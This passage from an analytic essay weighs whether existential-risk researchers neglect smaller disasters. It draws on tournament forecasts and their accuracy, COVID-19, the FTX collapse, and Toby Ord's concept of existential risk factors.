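| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

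The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction than about catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, the experts' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about seven times as high for extinction. For engineered pathogens, it was about four times as high for catastrophe and 100 times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the nuclear disagreement may have been more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of war. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI.

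Both groups in 2022 gave natural pandemics lower probabilities than the Oxford respondents had in 2008. The median Oxford estimate was a 5 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that killed a billion people, then about 15 per cent of humanity. After more than two years of COVID-19, both 2022 groups put the chance of one that killed 10 per cent of humanity at about 1 per cent. This suggests that living through a pandemic had not led forecasters to expect a far worse one, but it does not show that anyone had become less worried, because the respondents and the wording were different.

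The experts are useful for testing the foresight claim because many had links with the field. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Those links also make them a poor sample of epidemiologists or nuclear strategists in general. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey on pathogens. The organisers had kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the debates because they feared participants might produce dangerous information while explaining their answers.

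The lowest forecasts are the least reliable. In a survey of the public, respondents gave extinction probabilities about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had considered views, but the institute had not tested them for it. In a post about the tournament's lessons, Morris says that people often treat a tiny probability as zero, then exaggerate it when asked to think about it. These problems are much less serious for probabilities of 5 or 10 per cent, where most forecasts of lesser shocks lie.

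### Experts' forecasts of smaller disasters

A few of the tournament's questions were about disasters far too small to meet its definition of a catastrophe. If concern about extinction led people to underrate such disasters, the experts should have given lower forecasts for them than the superforecasters did.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 3.63% | 8.14% |
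| An engineered pathogen does so | 4% | 10.25% |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing at least 1,000 by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 by 2050 | About 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for four of the six. They were more pessimistic about large pandemics in particular, but there were few experts, so the differences could be partly chance.

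Both groups thought a pandemic that killed over 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, was much less likely than in the past. According to Williams, teams most often put the historical frequency of natural pandemics that deadly at 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 would be roughly 20 to 24 per cent. Most forecasters chose a lower figure because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made such pandemics less likely. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics had struck populations with no immunity to a disease already common elsewhere, which happens less often in a connected world. Teams also mentioned faster travel, ageing populations, and changes in climate and land use as reasons the risk might be higher.

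The forecasters may have been right to go below the historical rate. If they went too low, the superforecasters erred more, because their median was less than a fifth of that rate while the experts' was more than a third. An excessive focus on extinction cannot easily explain that difference, and a general trust in modern medicine is at least as good an explanation.

The experts' forecast for bioweapon attacks fits the critics' account much better. Specialists in biological risk gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, but their median forecast for the number of attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a disaster could happen. They may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The two forecasts also cover different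 periods, and someone who thought an attack possible but unlikely might still have entered zero as the most likely number. Still, a person who takes extinction by engineered disease seriously ought to be able to say how likely the smaller attacks are.

The tournament allows a more direct comparison on nuclear weapons, because the Forecasting Research Institute separated nuclear specialists from people who studied existential risk in general. The generalists gave a 9 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, while the specialists gave 4.5 per cent and members of the public 7 per cent. For 2024, the generalists' median was 3.3 per cent and the specialists' was 2 per cent. No such attack happened by then, which slightly favours the lower figure. The generalists showed no sign of underrating the risk of a limited nuclear attack, but only five generalists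 and four specialists answered, so the evidence is weak.

The tournament began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the nuclear scenario participants mentioned most often was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine or a perceived threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. Some thought the war had made the next two years unusually dangerous, while others said their colleagues were giving too much weight to recent news. This is evidence against the consequence claim, because at least some of these forecasters considered an indirect effect of a lesser shock.

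But the organisers asked for the overall chance of nuclear catastrophe, so nobody had to state how much the war had added to it. Finding that out would have taken two forecasts, one with the war and one without. A later survey shows that this method can work for other causes. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely they thought a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people was. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, and at 1.5 per cent if AI language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Researchers could ask in the same way how much a depression or a regional war would change the chance of a global catastrophe. The answers would still be opinions, but critics and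 defenders would be arguing about the same quantity.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59, probably because many questions had parts for different dates or countries.) The 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the main results.

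AI progressed faster than both groups expected, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the range of scores that AI systems achieved, while superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across the four questions, these probabilities averaged about 25 per cent for experts and about 10 per cent for superforecasters.

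The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast 4.50 dollars and the experts 3.50 dollars. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

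Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between someone in the middle of a group and someone in its bottom 3 per cent.

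However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that never happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

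This level of skill is modest and gives little support to either side. Someone who always predicted no change would have missed the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine. The result gives no reason to think the forecasters would have predicted these events, though it doesn't show that they would have missed them.

### Worry about extinction and short-term judgement

The accuracy study also found that participants who gave high probabilities of extinction did not score worse on the short-term questions. This is evidence against a broader version of the critics' complaint, that worrying about the worst outcomes makes people worse judges of what is likely to happen soon. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk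 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think that people may seek evidence for their views more freely when nothing will soon prove them wrong. If so, worry about extinction may distort long-range forecasts while leaving short-range ones largely unchanged. That would be a serious problem for the field's estimates of extinction, but not the one critics describe.

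Defenders cannot use the result to vindicate those estimates either, because short-term accuracy was unrelated to views about the distant future. The most accurate forecasters therefore gave no clear guidance about whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is nearer 1 or 6 per cent.

The study cannot rule out that worry about extinction impairs judgement of lesser shocks, because few of its 38 questions were about them. Most were about AI and energy technology, and none of the listed subjects was a financial crisis, a populist movement or a conventional war. The nuclear and bioweapons questions come closest, but they mostly asked about rare events over two or three years. Such questions distinguish poorly between good and bad forecasters. If 20 unrelated disasters each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them will. In that case, a forecaster who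 said 1 per cent for each would score better than one who correctly said 5 per cent.

With few questions, each participant's accuracy score also depends more on luck, which tends to hide any real connection between accuracy and other beliefs. A weak link between worry and poor judgement could therefore exist without appearing in the results, though a strong one is harder to reconcile with correlations near zero.

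The participants made their forecasts after COVID-19 had spread around the world and Russia had invaded Ukraine, so the tournament cannot show what similar people expected of either event in 2015 or 2019. The 2008 survey can show this only for a pandemic, and only for a period that ends in 2100. In both exercises, someone other than the participants chose most of the questions, and a researcher might give a sensible probability for a banking collapse when asked but never think to ask about one.

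More relevant outcomes will be known in 2030. Both groups expected the World Health Organization to have declared, by then, about two international health emergencies that each killed at least 10,000 people. The question about nuclear weapons killing more than 1,000 people also resolves that year. Morris points out that many of the short-term questions can't be used to tell who is right about extinction, because people worried about it and people who weren't gave similar answers. This matters less for the foresight claim, which is about the smaller disasters themselves.

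## COVID-19 and the collapse of FTX as test cases

Surveys show what forecasters say about a danger when asked. Real events can also show whether researchers were considering the danger unprompted and whether they did anything about it. COVID-19 and the November 2022 collapse of FTX often come up in arguments about existential-risk research. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners were funding a large programme of grants to protect humanity's long-term future. In each case, it helps to ask whether this kind of event was on the field's list, whether it fell within the field's task, how likely researchers thought it was, and what they did about it beforehand.

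### The size of the pandemic

The best measure of the pandemic's toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number predicted from earlier trends. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* gives 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19. The worst year was 2021, when deaths exceeded the expected number by 10.4 million, or 17.9 per cent. WHO's earlier *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) covered only 2020 and 2021 and gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The newer figures imply roughly 14 million for those two years, so the new total is higher mainly because it covers a longer period.

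The International Monetary Fund estimated in April 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world 13.8 trillion dollars in lost output by 2024 (Moneim, 2022, *Global output loss from COVID-19 to hit $13.8 tln by 2024*). This was partly a projection, but *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays*, a later paper on financing pandemic response, uses the same figure.

COVID-19 therefore passed both thresholds Bostrom and Cirkovic set in 2008, 10 million deaths and 10 trillion dollars. It fell far short of the thresholds other researchers preferred. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely defined a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, in early 2020, as the virus spread. He guessed that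 a biological event would start to threaten civilisation once it had killed about 10 per cent of humanity.

| Threshold for a global catastrophe | Deaths required | COVID-19's 22.1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic (clear case) | 10 million | About 220% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 100 million | About 22% |
| Lewis, for 80,000 Hours | About 780 million | About 3% |

Beckstead was already writing about hundreds of millions of deaths in 2015, so researchers did not raise the threshold after 2020 to excuse themselves, as critics might suspect. But thresholds vary so much that COVID-19 was either squarely within the field's task or well outside it, depending on the definition.

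So far the pandemic also looks like a disaster that civilisation will recover from. WHO reports that at its peak the pandemic reversed nearly a decade of progress in life expectancy, but that by 2023 global life expectancy was only slightly below its 2019 level. A few years of data cannot show whether the pandemic had lasting effects on politics or trust in institutions.

### What researchers said about pandemics before 2020

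Existential-risk researchers had considered pandemics well before COVID-19. Bostrom recommended disease surveillance in 2002. At the 2008 Oxford conference, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. Berger made biosecurity his first choice in 2014. It is harder to say whether researchers thought a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 fell within their field, and they debated a similar question in 2017.

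The debate began when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American think tank that studies epidemics and bioterrorism, tried to distinguish the worst biological dangers from the rest. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and colleagues, 2017) defined such risks as events in which biological agents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, could cause "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies could not control even by working together. The definition also covered lasting damage to economies, international relations and the stability of societies, and set no minimum number of deaths. On a plain reading, COVID-19 meets this definition or comes close to it.

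Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) quotes experts who stressed different things when commenting on the definition. Jaime Yassif, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, was most concerned about new pathogens, especially ones that people might engineer in the coming decades. Elizabeth Cameron of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, thought the world was unprepared for a fast-spreading airborne pandemic that killed many of those infected. Lone Simonsen and Cecile Viboud wanted more study of past natural pandemics. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that such events "do not come with warning labels", and that if a single biological event killed 100 million people in the next 50 years, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its magnitude at the start.

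Lipsitch's remark counts against dividing the work by severity. A health agency that sees the first cases of a new disease does not know whether it will kill a thousand people or a billion. If specialists in the worst pandemics ignored every outbreak that looked survivable, they would probably also ignore the early weeks of an extreme one.

Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, went furthest towards the critics' position. They argued that a catastrophe need not be sudden, because several outbreaks that each had little impact, or an outbreak combined with a cyberattack, might produce one. They also thought deaths were probably not the best measure of harm, since a disease that disabled people for a long time could do more economic and social damage than one that killed them. They wrote that weak public health systems could turn "otherwise manageable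 biological risks" into catastrophic ones, citing slow delivery of vaccines during the 2009 influenza pandemic. A year later, Liu, Lauta and Maas complained that the field paid too little attention to vulnerability. Palmer and her colleagues worked on international security at Stanford, so their comment is better evidence that the idea was available to the field than that the field had adopted it.

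Other researchers at the time did concentrate on extinction, and one of their calculations shows how a disaster like COVID-19 could drop out of sight. Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether it was worth spending money to prevent extinction by bioweapons. They considered a programme that would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century, at a cost of about 250 billion dollars. They worked out the cost of saving one year of life as

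C / (N × L × R)

where C is the programme's cost, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each event would destroy, and R is the proportion of the risk that the programme removes. They assumed a reduction of 20 per cent for ordinary biological attacks and only 1 per cent for extinction, since someone who wanted to kill everyone would design a pathogen to defeat medicine. Extinction would destroy about 10¹⁶ life-years on their figures. For attacks with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, they calculated a cost of 250,000 to 2.5 million dollars per life-year. For extinction, the cost ranged from 12.5 cents to 1,600 dollars, depending on how they estimated the probability. They concluded that preventing extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity.

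Millett and Snyder-Beattie's comparison covers disasters with at most 100,000 deaths and extinction, but nothing in between. If we add one pandemic per century that kills 20 million people, and keep their assumption of 50 lost years per victim, the programme would save 200 million life-years at 1,250 dollars each. That is within their range for preventing extinction, though near the expensive end. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so 10 years per victim might be more realistic, which would raise the cost to 6,250 dollars per life-year. Preventing extinction is still more cost-effective on most of their models, but by much less than they reported.

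The gap could even reverse for a government that cares mainly about people alive now. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits, the cost per life-year of preventing extinction rose to at least $110,000 in two of their three models. At the same discount rates, preventing the added pandemic would cost at most a few thousand dollars per life-year.

They left out natural pandemics because they were comparing deliberate attacks, and no attack had ever killed millions. But they took the 20 per cent figure from a World Bank estimate of how many pandemics better health systems would prevent, and then did not count that prevention among the programme's benefits. Counting it would have made the programme look better and the special focus on extinction look less important.

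The same paper contains one of the few published guesses at the chance that a survivable disaster leads to an existential one, a quantity missing from most of this dispute. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a global pandemic caused by research on dangerous pathogens would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an existential disaster, including cases where civilisation permanently collapsed after a bad outbreak. They called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and thought it was much too low. It is a twentieth of the 0.2 percentage points in the invented example. COVID-19 cannot test it, since under almost any estimate a pandemic would probably not cause a permanent collapse.

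### Whether the preparations helped

Open Philanthropy was the main funder of this work. Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants there, the largest of which at the time gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. The funder was content with this split because both small and large outbreaks require disease surveillance, distribution of medicines and emergency medical teams, and because stopping an epidemic early is an important way to prevent a catastrophic pandemic.

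This is direct evidence against the claim that a focus on the worst cases left nothing for milder ones. Open Philanthropy's motive was nonetheless the long-term future. In EA Global's *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update* (2018), Claire Zabel, a program officer there, said that she thought about biosecurity in terms of risks that could derail or destroy civilisation, and that the organisation did more to help people now through other programmes. So a funder with the narrow motive that critics complain about paid for fairly broad work. In an earlier talk, however, Zabel (2017) said that effective altruists had known about biosecurity for a while but had not explored it as deeply as AI, farm animal welfare or global poverty.

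There is better evidence that relevant work was funded than that it saved lives. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center ran an exercise called Event 201, in which officials and business leaders responded to an imaginary coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The scenario closely resembled COVID-19, but there is little evidence that the exercise changed how governments behaved a few months later.

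The Global Health Security Index is a more awkward example. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, grants it received from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018 helped develop the index, which scores countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had high COVID-19 death rates for rich countries. The index measured plans, laboratories and legal powers, which help only if leaders use them and the public cooperates. The critics who stress institutions and trust have a strong case here, though the people who made the index were mostly health security specialists with no special interest in extinction.

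Some work on extreme pathogens had little to offer against COVID-19. Better monitoring of secret state weapons programmes, for example, would not have slowed a natural virus. Other measures suited both extreme pathogens and COVID-19. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended vaccine templates that scientists could adapt to new pathogens, because an attacker might use one that nobody had seen before. In 2020 companies used this kind of technology to design COVID-19 vaccines very quickly. Governments and firms had paid to develop it, so the field deserves credit for the recommendation but not for the vaccines.

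Lewis described this overlap in his guide for 80,000 Hours. He called most measures "dual purpose". Surveillance, for example, can detect both large and small outbreaks. But he advised specialists against simply adding money to conventional biosecurity, which he compared to buying a stock market index. He thought they could do better by choosing the parts most relevant to the worst cases. That makes sense if others are paying for the rest. He also said the existing effort was large but imperfectly allocated, and the United States alone planned to spend around 3 billion dollars on biosecurity in 2019. Yassif's 40 million dollars, spread over several years, was little more than 1 per cent of that.

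Given those sums, it seems unreasonable to blame the field for failing to prevent the pandemic. Some people have blamed it anyway because the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. *Why did EA organizations fail at fighting to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic?*, an online discussion of effective altruist groups, includes the objection that many of these groups were worried about research that makes pathogens more dangerous and were already trying to prevent it. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, but if it did come from a laboratory, researchers in the field had identified the right hazard and had too little influence over it. That would be a serious failure, but it would not show that they overlooked lesser disasters.

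### What researchers said and did from 2020

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, as countries were closing their borders. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, he said that the Black Death might have reached the threshold of 10 per cent of humanity killed, while the 1918 influenza killed only a few per cent. He thought neither really posed an existential risk. He noted that European civilisation did not collapse although about a third of its people died, and said that humanity seems "more robust than some give us credit for".

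This was a claim about collapse, and nothing in the pandemic contradicted it, though it sounds dismissive beside the news of that spring. Lewis was more explicit about the present, calling COVID-19 a humanitarian crisis that would probably get much worse and saying that it was well worth spending a great deal to reduce disasters of this kind. He also thought it unlikely to do as much harm as any of four historical plagues, the smallest of which, the plague of Justinian, killed about 3 per cent of humanity on his figures. COVID-19 killed about 0.3 per cent, so he was right in proportion to population, although its 22.1 million deaths were several times the 6 million he gave for the first outbreak of Justinian's plague.

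Lewis, a specialist in the field, called the threshold highly controversial in a guide for a general audience. He explained how one catastrophe might lead to others or leave civilisation less able to handle later dangers. He added that if recovery is reliable, people should focus more on extinction and less on other catastrophes. He therefore treated the dispute as one about recovery, not definitions. He did not estimate how a pandemic the size of COVID-19 would affect other existential risks.

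Many researchers dropped their usual subjects to work on the pandemic, which may explain the dip in the field's publications in 2020. One group, EpiFor, made forecasts and studied measures such as lockdowns and mask mandates. *How we failed*, written by its members, describes what went wrong. The group had wanted to give governments estimates of both the benefits of each measure and its burden on society. Their first draft included an online survey that asked people, for example, how a two-week closure of bars compared with a mask mandate. But academic studies usually estimate how far a measure reduces transmission, not the burden it imposes. The group also found that reviewers disliked skilled forecasters' numbers, which they considered unrigorous.

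If this account is right, the group's work lost much of what made it distinctive in the process of being published. The account is the group's own, and journal reviewers might describe the problem differently. Still, it suggests that habits formed in studying improbable catastrophes, such as making rough estimates when good data are lacking, could have been useful in an ordinary pandemic if the authorities had wanted to use them.

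Later assessments mostly treat COVID-19 as a warning about something larger. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, call the world "woefully unprepared" for it and describe it as a warning shot. *For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on what states owe one another, cites about 15 million deaths but says that COVID-19 has not had a very significant impact compared with the biological catastrophes that might still come. Critics could use this as a strong example of how a focus on the most extreme disasters changes what counts as significant. Yet the paper brings up COVID-19 to argue for cooperation between states that would also help in the next ordinary pandemic, the kind of disaster it plays down.

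Beckstead and his readers disagreed in 2015 about whether disasters teach societies to prepare for worse ones, and the early evidence from COVID-19 is discouraging. In *Global catastrophic biological risks*, a later guide for donors, Jason Matheny, who led White House policy on technology and national security before he ran the research organisation RAND, says that policymakers have "pandemic fatigue" and are tired of paying for preparedness. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center, also describes fatigue in government. Both men work to get more attention for biological risks, so they have a reason to judge the present level of attention too low. Still, if a pandemic that killed 22 million people made governments less willing to prepare for another, it would be an example of a lesser shock that increases vulnerability.

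### Cowen's argument from FTX

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges when it failed. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company could not pay because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's owners had funded the Future Fund, which began giving large grants in February 2022 for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including existential risk. Its staff resigned less than nine months later, as the exchange collapsed.

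The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could predict existential risk in systems that are far more complex and more distant. He added that many real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty", and that he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than try to fine-tune predictions.

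The most common reply was that Cowen had used "existential risk" in two senses. An existential risk to an organisation threatens its survival, but most organisations that close do no harm to humanity's future. Some critics responded with a parody in which a climatologist survives a mass shooting and a journalist asks why anyone should trust his forecasts of global temperature when he could not predict violence in his own neighbourhood. Being bad at one kind of prediction is weak evidence of being bad at another that relies on different knowledge. Detecting fraud requires access to accounts and suspicion of particular people, whereas estimating the danger from an engineered pathogen requires biology, some history and a lot of guesswork.

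The parody slightly understates the fund's responsibility. The climatologist was not responsible for public safety, whereas people who run a foundation are responsible for knowing whether its money will arrive. A closer comparison would be a climate institute that built its headquarters on a flood plain and bought no insurance. The fund's staff could also have seen a problem without suspecting fraud. Its money depended on a three-year-old company in an industry known for sudden crashes, and a fall in prices could have ended the programme even if nobody had broken the law.

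A second reply was that people had not considered whether FTX might collapse, rather than considered it and misjudged the odds. Nobody at the fund is known to have published a probability of a collapse. The fund had also run an open competition for project ideas, and apparently no entrant proposed investigating the fund's own donors. This excuses the staff as forecasters, but it is also a small example of what critics say existential-risk research did, which was to study a fixed list of dangers carefully and not look beyond it. Researchers acknowledge this problem in principle. In *The Precipice*, Ord reserved a 1 in 30 chance for unforeseen human-made existential risks. The collapse of FTX does not show whether that number is too low.

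Defenders also pointed out that few outsiders saw the collapse coming. Professional investors had valued the company at 32 billion dollars in January 2022, and firms such as Sequoia Capital and Temasek, with far more experience of examining company accounts, lost everything they had put in. A mistake that nearly everyone makes is weak evidence of bad judgement, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that before the collapse we thought the fund's staff equally likely to be good or bad judges of risk, and that 95 per cent of bad judges would have missed this danger. If 90 per cent of good judges would also have missed it, the failure should lower our confidence that the staff were good judges only from 50 to 49 per cent. If half of the good judges would have noticed it, our confidence should fall to 34 per cent.

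The first case seems a closer match for predicting fraud, and the second for noticing that a new cryptocurrency company was an unreliable source of money. That justifies somewhat less trust in the fund's management, but it casts much less doubt on existential-risk research in general, since most of the people who estimated the dangers of pandemics or nuclear war had no part in managing the fund. The tournament described earlier, with 38 resolved questions and many participants, is better evidence about their judgement than a single surprise.

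FTX is an even weaker example of a neglected lesser shock. Its collapse was not on the field's list of global dangers, but it was too small to belong there. It caused no direct deaths, and customers' deposits were short by about 8 billion dollars. That is less than a thousandth of the economic loss from COVID-19, and below the 10 billion dollars of damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small to count as a global catastrophe.

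The collapse of FTX fell within the field's task in one way. Anyone who believed that the Future Fund's grants would reduce existential risk also had to believe that losing them would leave the risk higher than it could have been. So by the field's own reasoning, protecting the source of the money was part of the work. The same would be true of a malaria charity, so the case shows nothing specific to an interest in extinction.

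These objections weaken Cowen's inference about forecasting more than his preference for good institutions. FTX had poor accounts and almost no independent oversight, and stronger institutions might have exposed the fraud without anyone predicting it. But anyone who invests in institutions still has to decide which ones. Choosing between an agency that inspects laboratories and one that inspects banks requires some view of how likely each kind of disaster is and how much harm it would do.

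### The limits of two chosen cases

COVID-19 and the collapse of FTX are discussed here because they happened and people remember them, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a researcher had given a 10 per cent chance to each of 30 possible shocks, and three of them occurred. Her forecasts would have been about right. But a critic who looked only at those three could truthfully say that she had called each one unlikely, and someone who looked only at the other 27 could call her alarmist.

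A proper count would therefore include shocks that researchers feared but that stayed small or never came. Biosecurity has several examples, including H5N1 bird flu and the 2009 influenza pandemic, which Schoch-Spana and colleagues reviewed alongside the influenza of 1918. Experts had worried for years that H5N1 would spread easily between people, but by 2020 it had not. The 2009 pandemic did spread around the world but killed far fewer people than many had feared. Someone who judged biosecurity experts by those two cases would accuse them of exaggeration rather than the complacency that COVID-19 might suggest.

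Nobody seems to have made such a count for existential-risk research. It would require a list of every specific warning with its date, its outcome, and any stated probability. Many warnings had no probability or deadline, so they often could not be marked right or wrong. If a disaster did not happen, that would not show the warning was wrong, because the warning may have led people to prevent it.

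Hindsight also distorts judgements about preparations. In 2017 an influenza pandemic looked at least as likely as a coronavirus pandemic, although after 2020 it seems obvious that funders should have spent more on masks, ventilation and coronavirus vaccines. Money for influenza vaccines might have done little against COVID-19. It is fairer to judge funders' choices by whether they were reasonable given what people knew at the time. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's decision to support a center that planned to devote two thirds of its money and staff time to general health security looks good, because such work did not depend on guessing the pathogen.

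The choice of cases also affects the verdict on the whole field. Its members studied pandemics more than any other lesser shock, so COVID-19 shows them at their best. A financial crisis or a slide into authoritarian government would have tested them on subjects about which they had published little and made few forecasts. Open Philanthropy's grants are still a well-documented counterexample to the claim that a focus on extinction always leads people to ignore smaller disasters. To find out how often it does, someone would have to compare extinction-focused groups with others on a list of shocks chosen before checking which had occurred.

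## Counting lesser shocks as existential risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed a way to bring lesser shocks into the study of existential risk without changing what counts as an existential catastrophe. He called a condition an existential risk factor if it raises total existential risk, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe itself. A war that killed 20 million people would not end humanity, but it would be a risk factor if it made governments more willing to develop engineered pathogens.

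Ord borrowed the idea from research on global health, his earlier subject. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease count deaths by disease, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also estimate how much less illness there would be if nobody smoked. A smoker's fatal heart attack appears under heart disease in one count and under smoking in the other. Both are correct, because heart disease killed the smoker and not smoking might have prevented the death. Existential-risk researchers had mostly counted by direct cause, with separate estimates for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and Ord wanted them to count by risk factor as well.

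### Measuring a factor

To measure a factor, a researcher estimates total existential risk twice, once with the factor at its present level and once without it:

contribution of the factor = total risk at its present level − total risk without it

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), for example, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers for the next hundred years would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so great-power war would contribute about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He explained that countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, but he gave no calculation for the one-tenth figure.

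The result has the same units as an estimate for a single hazard, so people can compare the two directly. Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural hazards combined at roughly 1 in 10,000 for the century. On his figures, great-power war contributes more than 160 times as much. Yet he thought many effective altruists would admire someone who worked on asteroids and feel little kinship with someone who tried to ease tensions between the United States and China.

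Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 5 per cent chance this century and a 2 per cent chance of ending human potential if it happened, for a combined risk of 1 in 1,000. Even if peace between the great powers eliminated that risk, it would account for only 0.1 of the 1.7 points. Most of the rest would have to come from AI and engineered pandemics, whose risks he put at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30.

Ord also doubted a common argument about "double catastrophes", in which one disaster strikes while people are still struggling with another. If two unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. For climate change, he supposed that extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance and would make extinction by a natural pandemic ten times as likely. He put that pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000, so warming would add less than 0.005 percentage points. But if more moderate warming strained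 governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 1.2 points, more than 250 times as much.

That is slightly above Ord's guess for climate change as a risk factor, which was between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He admitted that he was only sketching combinations of numbers, and that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change more dangerous than he did. Still, the comparison is useful to critics of the field who want to show that a recession or a pandemic matters for existential risk. They would do better to look for small effects on the largest risks than for large effects on small ones.

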